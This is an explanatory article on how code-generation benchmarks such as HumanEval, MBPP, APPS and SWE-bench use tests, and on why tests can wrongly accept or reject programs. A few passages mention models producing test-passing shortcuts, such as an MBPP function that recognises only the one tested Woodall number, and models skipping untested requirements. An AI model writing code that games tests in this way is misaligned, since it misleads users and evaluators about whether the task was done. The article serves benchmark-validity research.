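# Test-based evaluation of code generation: problems, tests, reference solutions and the validity of benchmarks

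## What test-based evaluation of code is

Test-based evaluation is the usual way to measure how well a language model writes programs. An evaluator takes a problem from a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of problems with a scoring rule, and describes it to the model in words. The model returns a program. A script called the harness runs the program on tests that the benchmark's makers have prepared and counts the problem as solved if every test passes, so nobody has to read the program. The score is the percentage of problems solved.

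In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite a count of 210 new code benchmarks in 2024 and 316 in 2025, and note that nearly all code benchmarks follow this scheme. Any flaw in the scheme would therefore affect nearly all of them.

### A problem small enough to check by hand

Suppose the problem is "return the second-largest number in a list". That sentence is the *prompt*: everything the solver learns about the task. The author of the problem also writes a *reference solution*, which ships with the benchmark and which the solver normally does not see:

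```python
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))[-2]
```

Here `set` drops repeated values, `sorted` puts the rest in ascending order, and `[-2]` picks the last but one. For the list [4, 9, 7] the result is 7. Then the author writes a *test suite*, perhaps just two checks:

```python
assert second_largest([4, 9, 7]) == 7
assert second_largest([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3
```

The program under test is the *submission*. In software testing, the *oracle* is whatever determines the right answer, such as 7 in the first check. The oracle could be the author's own arithmetic, or it could be the reference solution, if the author ran it and copied its output. The choice makes no difference for [4, 9, 7], but it does for more unusual lists.

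Suppose a submission is `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which leaves out `set`. It agrees with the reference on every list whose largest value occurs only once, so it passes both tests. On [9, 9, 4], though, the reference returns 4 and the submission returns 9. If the author wanted the second-largest *distinct* value, the submission is wrong. A wrong submission that passes every test is a *false acceptance*. Tests that check less than the task requires are *weak tests*.

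Now suppose the author adds a third test by running the reference on [9, 9]. `set` reduces the list to one value, so the index `[-2]` is out of range and Python raises an IndexError. The new test therefore expects an IndexError. A careful submission that returns `None` when a list has no second-largest number will fail it. The IndexError is *incidental behaviour*, something the reference happens to do but the task does not require. Failing the careful submission is a *false rejection*, which occurs when a correct submission fails at least one test. Tests that require details the prompt leaves open are *overspecified*.

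Both definitions depend on the word "correct", but the one-line prompt does not fully determine what counts as correct. For example, the second-largest number in [9, 9, 4] could reasonably be 9 or 4. The author's *intended behaviour* may be definite, but if the prompt conveys only part of it and a competent reader could not infer the rest, the prompt is *underspecified*. This is easy to fix in such a small problem. HumanEval, a benchmark described below, has a very similar problem about the second-smallest number. The software company MacPaw publishes a Swift version whose prompt covers both repeated values and short lists by including an instruction to return `nil` if no such element exists and an example in which [1, 1] gives `nil`.

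### Why running programs replaced comparing texts

Around 2020, most researchers scored a generated program without running it. They compared its text with the reference solution, either exactly or with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts overlapping runs of words. The problem of finding the second-largest number in a list shows why this works badly. The program `sorted(set(xs))[-1]` differs from the reference by one character but returns the largest number instead. A loop that tracks the two highest values has almost no text in common with the reference but can be correct.

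*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, argued that text comparison cannot account for the huge space of programs that do the same thing in different ways. It also gave a practical reason for using tests, which is that human developers already judge code by whether it passes them. When the paper compared BLEU scores for Codex's programs, the scores of passing and failing programs overlapped heavily. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) likewise found little correlation between BLEU and the share of programs that passed their tests, and *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) found that the two sometimes moved in opposite directions. Work on translating pseudocode had already evaluated generated code by running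 it in 2019.

The case against BLEU is strong, but it is weaker as a case for tests, because all three groups counted a program as correct if it passed the tests. A program that fails a sound test certainly misbehaves on some input, but one that passes may still misbehave on inputs nobody tried.

### Single functions: HumanEval and MBPP

In the simplest format, the model writes one function. Chen and colleagues built HumanEval, a set of 164 such problems. The prompt is the function's first line and its docstring, a short description at the top of a Python function that often includes an example or two. In one problem, the function must return the sum of the odd numbers in even positions of a list; for example, [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12. Each problem has a working function body as its reference solution and an average of 7.7 tests. The team wrote every problem by hand because Codex had trained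 on a large part of GitHub, the main public host of source code, where solutions to existing exercises are easy to find. They ran the submissions in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because a program of unknown quality can damage the machine that runs it. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8%, while GPT-3, which had no special training on code, solved none.

Austin and colleagues at Google introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) in a paper a month later. It is larger, with 974 problems, and was made more hurriedly. Crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python each wrote a short problem statement, a function that solves it and three `assert` lines like the ones above. The researchers then ran a program to confirm that every reference solution passes its own tests. This check catches typing errors, but not a misunderstanding that the crowdworker carried into both the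 solution and the tests.

Each MBPP prompt includes all three of the problem's tests. One problem asks for a function that recognises Woodall numbers (1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383, ...). Only one of its tests uses an actual Woodall number, 383, and the model wrote a function that returns true for 383 and false for everything else. Austin and colleagues considered such cases rare. Ordinary weak tests were a bigger problem. Another problem asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string, but no test string contains that character more than twice. Every solution they sampled from their best model deleted all occurrences and passed. To estimate how common this was, they wrote harder tests for 50 problems. The model had a passing solution for 33 of them under the original tests and for 29 under the harder ones, so about 12% of the apparent successes were false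 acceptances, though this is a rough estimate because the sample was small.

The prompts had faults as well. For example, "Write a python function to count the number of squares in a rectangle" can mean several things. Austin and colleagues reviewed and edited part of the collection by hand and compared the original and edited versions of 100 problems, 71 of which had changes to their wording or tests. Their largest model solved 63% of the originals and 79% of the edited versions. A couple of the problems whose results changed had not been edited, so a little of the gain is luck, but most of the 16 points came from changing the benchmark.

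### Contest problems

Programming contests used automatic judging long before language models existed. The prompt is a longer text with a story, a precise description of the input and output, and one or more worked examples. The contestant submits a whole program that reads the input as text and prints its answer. The tests are pairs of input and expected output, most of which the contestant does not see. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested DeepMind's AlphaCode system this way and gives a typical problem named Backspace. The program must decide whether someone typing one string could produce a second string by pressing backspace in place of any of the first string's letters. For example, "ababa" can produce "ba" but not "bb". The program prints YES or NO, and the judge accepts any mix of upper and lower case.

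Contests also require programs to be fast enough. Backspace allows two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory for inputs of up to 200,000 characters in total. A program that tries every combination of key presses would eventually give the right answer, but it would exceed the time limit and fail. Speed is part of the intended behaviour here, and the prompt states the time limit.

The reference solution is less prominent in this format because contest sites tend to hold many accepted human solutions to the same problem. APPS, collected by Hendrycks and colleagues, has 10,000 problems from such sites, with 232,421 human solutions and 131,777 tests. Some problems ask for a function and others for a complete program. Hendrycks and colleagues reported two scores, the average share of tests passed and the "strict accuracy", which counts only problems where every test passes. The best model they tested,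 GPT-Neo, passed about 10% of the tests but fully solved only about 1% of the problems. Later benchmarks have mostly kept the strict rule. This is sensible, since a program that handles 17 cases out of 18 still has a bug, but it also means that a single bad test can cause a correct submission to fail.

Some APPS problems have only two tests, and a model can pass them by guessing when the answer is YES or NO. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand the 12 two-test problems that GPT-Neo had passed, and found that 8 of the solutions were wrong. They reported a false positive rate below 1%, dividing those 8 by the nearly 900 two-test problems that the model had not really solved. The calculation is correct, but a reader of the score probably wants to know what share of the passing solutions were wrong, which was two thirds for these problems. They also assumed that the tests rejected no correct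 solutions, because the contest sites have many users who would have noticed.

### Repository tasks: from a pull request to a test suite

Professional programmers usually change large existing programs rather than write a lone function from a one-line description, and the third format copies that work. It is modelled on SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) assembled from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. A project's code and its history make up a *repository*. Users report a bug or request a feature by opening an *issue*. A developer who has a fix submits it as a *pull request*, a bundle of changes to the code, and the maintainers merge it if they approve. Jimenez and colleagues turned these records into tasks as follows.

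1. They collected 93,139 pull requests and kept those that the maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (signalled by a phrase such as "fixes #24") and that changed at least one test file. This left 11,407 candidates.
2. They split each pull request in two. Changes to files with a word like "test" in their path became the test patch. All other changes became the reference solution, which in this format goes by the name *gold patch*. The text of the issue became the prompt.
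3. They restored the repository to its state just before the pull request, added the test patch and ran the tests in the affected files.
4. They applied the gold patch and ran the same tests again.
5. They compared the two runs. Tests that went from failing to passing are the *evaluation tests*, which are supposed to show that the issue is fixed. Tests that passed both times are the *regression tests*, which guard what already worked. The benchmark ignores the remaining tests.
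6. They dropped every candidate without an evaluation test. They also dropped those whose first run produced errors that hinted at a missing name, since a solver can hardly guess what the original developer called a new function. In the end 2,294 tasks remained, more than a third of them from the web framework Django.

To grade a submission, the harness restores the old repository, adds the test patch, applies the model's changes and runs the tests. A task counts as resolved if all its evaluation and regression tests pass, and the *resolve rate* is the share of tasks resolved. The median task has one evaluation test and 51 regression tests.

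OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes a task where test-based evaluation works as intended. In the algebra library SymPy, the function `kernS` crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The issue shows the crash, and the evaluation test calls `kernS` on the same input and checks the result, so no sensible fix could fail it. But a patch that handled only this string would also pass, so even a fair test can be weak.

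SWE-bench differs from HumanEval and MBPP in where its tests come from. A developer wrote them to check one particular fix, usually with that fix already in view, and not to grade other people's code. The benchmark's makers then selected tests by how that fix, the gold patch, performed on them, so it scores 100% by construction. Jimenez and colleagues list it as a strength that models may find solutions quite unlike the original. The only step above that checks whether the tests would accept such solutions is the filter for missing names.

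### What people use the scores for

Test-based evaluation is most visibly used to compare models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that it scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a later repository-level benchmark, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 54.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

People also use the scores to track progress. On HumanEval, success rates have climbed from single digits to over 95%, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). The best model in the original SWE-bench paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the top score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

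The third use is in safety decisions. OpenAI made SWE-bench one of the evaluations behind its Preparedness Framework, its procedure for tracking dangerous capabilities, because a model that can do software engineering on its own is closer to acting autonomously in general. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are a developer's arguments that a system is safe enough to release.

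A benchmark can be good enough for one of these purposes and useless for another. Suppose a tenth of its tasks have tests that no correct submission can pass. The ranking of models probably survives, because they all lose roughly the same amount. The progress curve becomes misleading, because it will flatten just under 90% and look like a limit of the technology. OpenAI faced this problem with SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had screened. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) opens with the question of whether the models or the tasks were to blame. In the hypothetical benchmark, a safety team that had set its warning threshold at 95% would be worst off, since no model could reach it. False rejections are the dangerous error for that team,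 because they hide what a model can do. Someone deciding whether to merge a model's code without reading it should worry about false acceptances instead.

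## A formal model of problems, tests and correct solutions

Let C be the set of all programs with the intended behaviour, and let A(T) be the set of all programs that pass every test in the suite T. Readers of a benchmark score want to know how many submissions belong to C, but the harness can only check whether they belong to A(T). False acceptances are the programs in A(T) ∖ C, which pass every test but lack the intended behaviour, and false rejections are the programs in C ∖ A(T), which have the intended behaviour but fail at least one test.

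A program has to pass every test to be in A(T). Adding a test t can therefore throw programs out of A(T), but it can never bring one in:

A(T ∪ {t}) ⊆ A(T)

Adding a test can remove false acceptances but cannot create any, and it can create false rejections but cannot remove any. Deleting a test, or loosening it to accept more answers, has the opposite effect. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) warn in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that a loosened test can accept wrong programs along with the correct ones it was meant to admit, so anyone who repairs a test has to check for both false acceptances and false rejections.

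They also point out that it is easier to prove that a test is too weak than that it is too strict. One wrong program that passes is enough to show that a test is too weak. When a program fails, however, someone has to judge whether the program itself is wrong, using an informally worded prompt.

Getting A(T) close to C is hard when a task has many requirements. *When Requirements Interact* (2026) describes generating coding tasks with interdependent requirements, along with their tests. Automated reviews found a mismatch between tests and requirements in 2,267 of 3,067 candidate tasks (74%). Some runs that violated several requirements revealed missing checks, while some valid runs failed because of unintended restrictions. In one batch, the review approved only 766 of the 3,275 tasks that were hard enough to keep.

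### Four programs on four inputs

Take four programs for the second-largest problem. One is the reference, `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`. A "guarded" version does the same but returns `None` if the list has fewer than two distinct values. The third program is `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which keeps repeated values. The fourth is a loop that tracks the two highest values and starts both at 0:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
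    first = second = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > first:
            first, second = x, first
        elif second < x < first:
            second = x
    return second
```

The table shows what each program returns.

| Program | [3, 1, 2] | [-1, -2, -3] | [5, 5, 3] | [9, 9] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2 | -2 | 3 | IndexError |
| Guarded version | 2 | -2 | 3 | `None` |
| `sorted(xs)[-2]` | 2 | -2 | 5 | 9 |
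| Loop from 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

If the only test is that [3, 1, 2] gives 2, all four programs are in A(T). A second test, that [-1, -2, -3] gives -2, removes the loop. Removing it has no downside, because the loop returned 0, which is not in the list.

The input [5, 5, 3] is less clear, because the prompt does not specify whether the answer is 3 or 5. Suppose the author runs the reference and copies its output, so that the test expects 3 and `sorted(xs)[-2]` fails. If the author wanted the second-largest distinct value, the test is right to reject that program. If the author wanted repeated values to count separately, `sorted(xs)[-2]` is the only correct program of the four, and the suite rejects it while accepting an incorrect reference. If the author never thought about repeats and would accept either answer, the new test wrongly rejects a correct submission. The table is the same in all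 three cases, but C is different.

Adding the IndexError test on [9, 9] would leave only the reference in A(T), but a less strict suite can make both kinds of error. For example, a suite with [3, 1, 2] and [5, 5, 3] but no negative numbers accepts the loop, which is wrong on any reading of the prompt, and rejects `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which is right on two of the three readings above.

### What the tests, the prompt and the reference each pin down

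Yao and colleagues describe the same situation in terms of behaviours. They write B(T) for the behaviour that the tests check, B(P) for the behaviour that the prompt requires, and B(G) for everything the reference solution does. B(P) includes requirements that the prompt states and requirements that follow from it together with the documented behaviour of the existing code. TestJack, their tool for auditing submissions that have passed, assumes that these sets are nested:

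B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

The inclusions reverse when restated for sets of programs, because fewer programs satisfy a longer list of requirements. Suppose for now that C contains exactly the programs that do what the prompt requires. The first inclusion then implies that every program in C passes the tests, so there are no false rejections. The second implies that the reference is in C. The only remaining possible error is a false acceptance, in which a program passes the tests but lacks some behaviour in B(P) that no test checks.

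The nesting can fail in three ways.

1. The tests may check something that the prompt does not require, as the IndexError test does. These are the overspecified tests.
2. The prompt may require something that the reference does not do. Suppose the prompt said to return `None` when there is no second-largest number. The reference would crash on [9, 9], so it would not be in C. A correct test for this requirement would fail on the reference, and a benchmark maker who keeps only tests that the reference passes would throw it away.
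3. The tests may check for something that the reference does not do, in which case the reference fails its own suite. Benchmark makers mostly prevent this by running the reference before release.

Yao and colleagues set all three cases aside and note that the task needs repair in the first two. The first case does little harm to their work because they examine only submissions that have already passed. The second is more serious because TestJack also discards any new test that the reference solution fails, so it would miss some wrong submissions.

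TestJack takes the requirement from the prompt and uses the reference only to confirm the expected answer. A test written from the prompt alone may contain a wrong expected answer, and nothing would reveal the mistake. Searching instead for any input on which the submission and the reference differ would turn up [9, 9] and mark the guarded version wrong because it does not crash.

Even if the nesting holds, the reference does many things that no test checks. Yao and colleagues divide this untested behaviour, B(G) ∖ B(T), into three parts. A submission must have the *stated* behaviour, which is written in the prompt, but need not copy the *incidental* behaviour. The disputes are about the *implied* behaviour, which the author left out of the prompt because any reader would supposedly know it. In one task they examined, the user can name an output format and a file together, as in `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`.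 The reference also handles file names that themselves contain a colon, but many submissions do not. The prompt does not mention such names, and no test includes one.

Whether those submissions are wrong depends on what a reader could have inferred. Yao and colleagues therefore distinguish the implied behaviour that the prompt's author has in mind from the part of it that a reader can work out. The prompt is underspecified if the author has requirements in mind that a reader can't work out. The nesting then holds for the author but not for the solver, who cannot tell these extra requirements from incidental behaviour.

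Yao and colleagues use the evaluated models as readers, because nobody can directly observe what a reader could infer from the prompt. A model "skips" an unstated requirement if most of its passing attempts fail a test for that requirement. If more than half of the models skip it, they blame the prompt. Otherwise, they blame the submissions that lack it. The rule is sensible as a rough guide but, as they acknowledge, skipping a requirement is different from not understanding it. Models may leave a requirement out because training did not reward untested behaviour or because their instructions asked for minimal changes, and several models may share the same misreading.

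### Why no finite suite settles correctness

Suppose the author revises the prompt to ask for the second-largest distinct value and promises that every list has at least two distinct values. C is now definite, but no finite number of tests can make A(T) equal to it. For any finite suite, one can write a program that stores the expected answer for each tested list and returns 0 for every other list. This program passes the suite but is wrong on almost all other lists. The MBPP solution that recognised only the Woodall number 383 was a program of this kind.

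Restricting the inputs to a finite range helps little in practice. There are 2^96, or about 8 × 10^28, lists of three 32-bit integers, and a machine that ran a billion tests per second would need about 2.5 trillion years to try them all. As the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra put it in 1972, testing can "show the presence of bugs, but never their absence". *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997), a survey, quotes this line at its start.

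Three years after Dijkstra, Goodenough and Gerhart published a theorem that seems to contradict him. *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) showed that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. The theorem concerns a *criterion*, which is a rule for what counts as a thorough set of tests, such as "include at least one list with a negative number". Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, gives the two definitions it needs in logical notation. In words:

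- A criterion is *reliable* for a program if all test sets that satisfy the criterion give the same verdict on it.
- A criterion is *valid* for a program if, whenever the program has an error, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion makes it fail.

If a criterion is both reliable and valid, passing one test set that satisfies it proves the program correct. Suppose the program passed such a set but still had an error. By validity, some other set that satisfies the criterion would make it fail. By reliability, every such set would then make it fail, including the one it passed, which is a contradiction.

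The loop from the table shows why this is hard to use. The loop fails exactly when the second-largest value is negative. The criterion "use only lists of positive numbers" is reliable for the loop, because the loop passes every such test set, but not valid, because none of those sets reveals the error. "Use any lists of three distinct numbers" is valid, because [-1, -2, -3] is allowed, but not reliable, because someone might choose [3, 1, 2] instead. "Include at least one list whose second-largest value is negative" is both reliable and valid, but only someone who already knew about the bug would think of it.

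Weyuker and Ostrand showed in 1980 that every criterion has at least one of the two properties for any given program, so having only one is no achievement. If a criterion is not valid, there is an error that none of its test sets detects, so they all give the same result and the criterion is reliable. Howden had already shown in 1976 that no computable criterion guarantees both properties. According to Zhu, Hall and May, research then moved from ideal criteria to practical approximations, such as running every statement at least once. Goodenough and Gerhart had shown by example that running every statement, or even every path, is usually not enough. The loop is another example, since the single list [3, 1, 2] runs every line and the loop passes.

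Drawing a conclusion about all inputs from a finite number of passed tests requires an assumption that the tests cannot justify. Bougé discusses one, the *uniformity hypothesis*, which holds that the inputs divide into regions and that the program is either right on every input in a region or wrong on every input in it. One test per region is then enough. For the loop, the regions are the lists with a negative second-largest value and all other lists. For `sorted(xs)[-2]`, they are the lists in which the largest value is repeated and those in which it is not.

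Choosing tests is harder for a benchmark's makers than for the testers this theory was developed for. Those testers had a single program and could study it to guess where its regions lay. A benchmark's makers fix the tests before the submissions exist, and different submissions have different regions.

### Adequacy relative to a set of alternatives

In 1982, Budd and Angluin proposed a weaker guarantee, which requires specifying beforehand which programs the tests must distinguish. Bergadano and Gunetti define it in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning* (1996). A test set for a program is *adequate* relative to a set of alternative programs if every alternative that agrees with the program on all the tests also agrees with it on every other input. In a benchmark, the program can be the reference solution and the alternatives can be likely wrong solutions.

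Bergadano and Gunetti also describe how to build such a set. The procedure starts with no tests and searches for an alternative that agrees with the program on all tests so far. If the alternative differs from the program on some input, the procedure adds that input as a test. If the alternative is equivalent to the program, the procedure removes it from the list. These steps repeat until no alternative is left. Each round eliminates at least one alternative, so the procedure ends if the list is finite.

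Suppose the program is the reference, and the alternatives are `sorted(xs)[-2]` and the loop. With no tests, both alternatives are possible. The procedure might pick `sorted(xs)[-2]` first and add [5, 5, 3], where its output differs from the reference's. The loop returns 3 on that list, as the reference does, so it isn't ruled out until the procedure adds [-1, -2, -3]. These two tests are adequate relative to the two alternatives.

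No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so the implementation searches for a distinguishing input only for a limited time. A more basic problem for benchmarks is that adequacy concerns differences from the reference, and not every difference is an error. Adequacy is therefore a good sign only if every alternative is wrong. For example, all four programs in the table behave differently on [9, 9], so a suite containing only that list is adequate relative to all three alternatives, even though it is the least fair test in the table.

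*Mutation testing* generates the alternatives automatically by planting small faults in a program. Each altered copy is a *mutant*, and a test set "kills" a mutant if it exposes a difference from the original. The share of non-equivalent mutants that a test set kills is a measure of its adequacy. Drawing broader conclusions from this share requires assuming the *coupling effect*, which is that tests that catch simple faults also catch complicated ones.

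*TestSuiteBench* (2026) uses this idea to grade test suites that models write from a specification. It has 165 tasks, with a median of 67 mutants each. One score is the share of a model's tests that the reference program passes, and another is based on the mutants that the tests kill. The second score ignores any test that the reference fails, since a test that fails every program would kill every mutant. This guards against wrong tests but not overspecified ones, because a test of the reference's incidental behaviour passes on the reference and may kill many mutants.

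The guarantee also covers only the alternatives on the list. Deleting `set` from the reference is an obvious mutation and gives `sorted(xs)[-2]`, but no single small change turns the reference into the loop. Bergadano and Gunetti doubted that any general-purpose list of alternatives would be useful, because each problem has its own likely mistakes, and they wanted the programmer to describe those mistakes. For a benchmark, the likely mistakes are those that language models make, and these change as the models change.

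### Tests and oracles together

So far a "test" has meant an input together with its expected answer. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, argue that testing theory had mostly taken the expected answer, or oracle, for granted. In their model, a test is only a sequence of inputs, and a separate oracle determines whether a program passes it. The specification is an ideal, the true requirements of the software, which any written document may describe wrongly. It corresponds to what we call the intended behaviour, and the prompt is a written document that may misdescribe it.

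They call an oracle *complete* for a test if every program that behaves correctly on the test passes it, and *sound* if every program that passes behaves correctly on the test. A *perfect* oracle is both. Their example of an incomplete oracle expects exactly 1⅓ and rejects a program that returns 1.3334, although that is accurate enough for the application. They say oracles are rarely sound in practice because an oracle may check only some of a program's outputs and miss a fault in the others.

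If the oracle is complete for every test, then C ⊆ A(T), and adding inputs cannot cause a false rejection. Adding [5, 5, 3] is therefore a problem only if the oracle is too strict. If the author would be happy with either 3 or 5, an oracle that accepts both is harmless, while one that accepts only 3 is too strict. False acceptances can come from a missing input or from an oracle that is too lenient, and adding inputs does not fix a lenient oracle. Staats and colleagues observe that researchers often assume complete oracles when they discuss how effective testing is, which for benchmarks amounts to assuming that false rejections do not occur.

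They also show that one cannot rate a set of inputs without knowing the oracle. In one example, a program reads a number at each step and should output the number from the step before. A bug makes it store double the number it reads, so the output cannot go wrong until the second step. Inputs range from -49 to 50, so there are 100 possible one-step tests. If the oracle checks only the output, all 100 together miss the bug, whereas a single random two-step test finds it with probability 0.99, missing it only if the first input is 0. If the oracle also checks the stored value, the 100 one-step tests are certain to find the bug and the two-step test finds it with probability 0.9999, so the one-step tests are now slightly better. The number of tests per problem therefore gives little indication of how many wrong programs a benchmark will catch.

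### Task validity and outcome validity

Comparing C with A(T) is only one part of checking whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for benchmarks that test agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps to complete a task. *Outcome validity* means that the evaluation reports success if and only if the agent has succeeded at the task. *Task validity* means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the capability the benchmark is meant to measure.

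For test-based evaluation, outcome validity is the condition A(T) = C. No finite suite achieves this over all programs, so a realistic requirement is that A(T) and C agree on the submissions that agents actually produce. Zhu, Jin and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified as an example of a failure of outcome validity, because an incorrect patch can pass its tests.

Task validity concerns the task itself and comes before any comparison of C with A(T). Their clearest example is from τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents and includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-changeable ticket. A trivial agent that returns nothing leaves the ticket unchanged, so the benchmark counts this as a success. This agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o, even though it had no information about ticket rules. Of the ten benchmarks the team examined,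 seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven had flaws in task validity.

For code, benchmark makers following their checklist should verify the tests, for example by hand, and measure the tests' quality with objective metrics such as code coverage. The worked example suggests trusting verification more than such metrics, because its reference solution is a single line of code and any test that runs it achieves full statement coverage.

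An underspecified prompt can count as a failure of task validity or of outcome validity. Suppose the author wants distinct values, the prompt does not mention this, and a test expects 3 for [5, 5, 3]. If correctness is judged by the author's intention, `sorted(xs)[-2]` is wrong and the test is right to reject it. Outcome validity then holds, but task validity does not, because a capable programmer could fail by guessing wrong. If correctness is judged by what the prompt conveys, the same submission is correct and the test is overspecified, so outcome validity fails. A benchmark maker will rewrite the prompt under the first view, or change the test to accept both answers under the second.

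## Choosing test inputs and comparing outputs in function and contest problems

Even when a prompt is clear, the makers of a function or contest benchmark must choose which inputs to run and how to compare each output with the expected answer. A missing input lets wrong programs pass. Correct programs can fail because an input breaks the problem's rules, the comparison accepts only one of several right answers, or the time limit is too tight.

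### Where test inputs come from

The examples below use a clarified version of the second-largest problem, in which the task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list with at least two distinct values.

People who write test inputs by hand, as the HumanEval team did, can target likely mistakes, such as mishandling repeated values, but will miss mistakes they didn't think of. Hand-written suites are also usually short, because every test takes effort. Contest organisers produce better suites than most. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) say that experts keep refining and extending contest suites, but that such tests are scarce and expensive.

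It takes less work to *mutate* existing inputs, or make small random changes to them. Changing the 2 in [3, 1, 2] to a 3 gives [3, 1, 3], which exposes the bug in `sorted(xs)[-2]` because it returns 3 instead of 1. But mutated inputs stay close to the originals. Small changes won't turn a list of three numbers into a list of 200,000, so programs that are too slow for long lists still pass. A mutation can also break the problem's rules. Changing [2, 1] to [2, 2] leaves only one distinct value, and a correct program may do anything with that list.

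A *generator* is a program, written by a person or a language model, that prints inputs. It can easily produce very long lists, but random values rarely hit special cases. If a generator draws ten whole numbers between 1 and a billion, the largest value is repeated in about one list in 200 million, so `sorted(xs)[-2]` will almost certainly pass. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, also criticizes test suites that just accumulate random data. A good generator therefore builds special cases on purpose. LiveCodeBench, a widely used benchmark of recent contest problems, uses a language model to write both random generators and edge-case generators.

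A *validator*, a program that checks an input against the constraints in the prompt, can screen inputs however they were produced. Here it would reject [2, 2]. *AutoCode* (2025) builds its test generation around a validator so that correct programs do not fail on malformed data. When *CodeHacker* (2026) ran a strict validator over tests from CodeContests, the dataset that Li and colleagues built for AlphaCode, only about 71% of them satisfied the constraints.

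The remaining method starts from programs known to be wrong and searches for inputs that make them fail. It follows Bergadano and Gunetti's procedure, with real submissions, which are plentiful on contest sites, as the alternative programs. *CodeHacker* automates the search with a language-model agent. The resulting tests target mistakes that people have made, but they may miss mistakes that don't appear in the collected submissions.

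*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods on 270 recent contest problems, using 50 tests per problem for each method. The problems had an average of 41 wrong human submissions each.

| Method | Wrong submissions rejected | Problems where every wrong submission was rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes inputs and answers (TestChain) | 68.3% | 11.9% |
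| Mutation of existing inputs (EvalPlus) | 71.1% | 15.2% |
| Random generators (LiveCodeBench style) | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| Generators guided by human solutions (SAGA) | 90.6% | 32.6% |

SAGA, their own method, shows a language model ten correct solutions to the problem, along with pairs made up of a user's correct solution and the same user's last wrong attempt before it. The model then writes scripts that produce inputs aimed at the differences between the paired solutions. Because SAGA uses wrong submissions and is scored on how many wrong submissions its tests reject, the comparison may favor it. But a version that used only the correct solutions still rejected 88.0%, so most of the advantage does not depend on seeing wrong submissions. On two thirds of the problems, at least one known wrong submission still passed SAGA's tests.

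### Why more random tests stop helping

A generator can easily produce thousands of tests, but Ma and colleagues found that detection levels off as tests are added, so quantity does not make up for weak tests. On problems from the contest site AtCoder, 100 random tests rejected 82.9% of wrong submissions, while 50 tests from SAGA rejected 93.8%.

They explain the plateau with a formula from survey sampling. Let p be the average chance that one test exposes a wrong program, and let ρ be the average correlation between tests, which is high if the tests tend to expose the same programs. Then n tests are worth only

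n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent tests, and the share of wrong programs they detect is roughly

1 − (1 − p)^n_eff

Suppose p is 0.2 and ρ is 0.1. Ten tests are then equivalent to 5.3 independent ones and detect about 69% of wrong programs. A hundred tests are equivalent to 9.2 and detect about 87%. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, which is 10, and detection approaches 89%.

This ceiling applies to an average over many wrong programs. Fresh random inputs will eventually break any single wrong program if the generator has some chance of producing an input that does. The average levels off because that chance is practically zero for some programs, such as `sorted(xs)[-2]` with the billion-valued lists. Raising the average further therefore requires a different generator, not a longer run of the same one.

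### The early measurements: AlphaCode and EvalPlus

In 2022, Li and colleagues checked by hand how many passing programs were correct. They had a model with a billion parameters make 200 attempts per problem on HumanEval, 10,000 on APPS and a million on CodeContests. From each benchmark, they picked 50 problems that the model had apparently solved and examined one passing program for each. Some of these programs gave wrong answers, and others were correct but too slow for the problem's time limit.

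| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | no time limits |
| CodeContests, original tests only | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

APPS has almost three times as many tests per problem as HumanEval, but twice the share of wrong programs among those that pass its tests. Li and colleagues note that some problems may have very few tests even when the average is high, and that several tests may check nearly the same case.

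The original CodeContests tests came largely from the contest site Codeforces, which shows only part of any test longer than about 400 characters, so the longest and hardest tests were unavailable. The team took steps to strengthen the suites.

1. They mutated existing inputs by flipping bits in binary inputs, raising or lowering integers at random, and swapping or changing characters in strings.
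2. They ran 30 correct human solutions on each new input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output.
3. They stopped at 200 new tests or ten hours of processor time per problem. For 6.3% of the problems, complicated input formats kept them from reaching 200.
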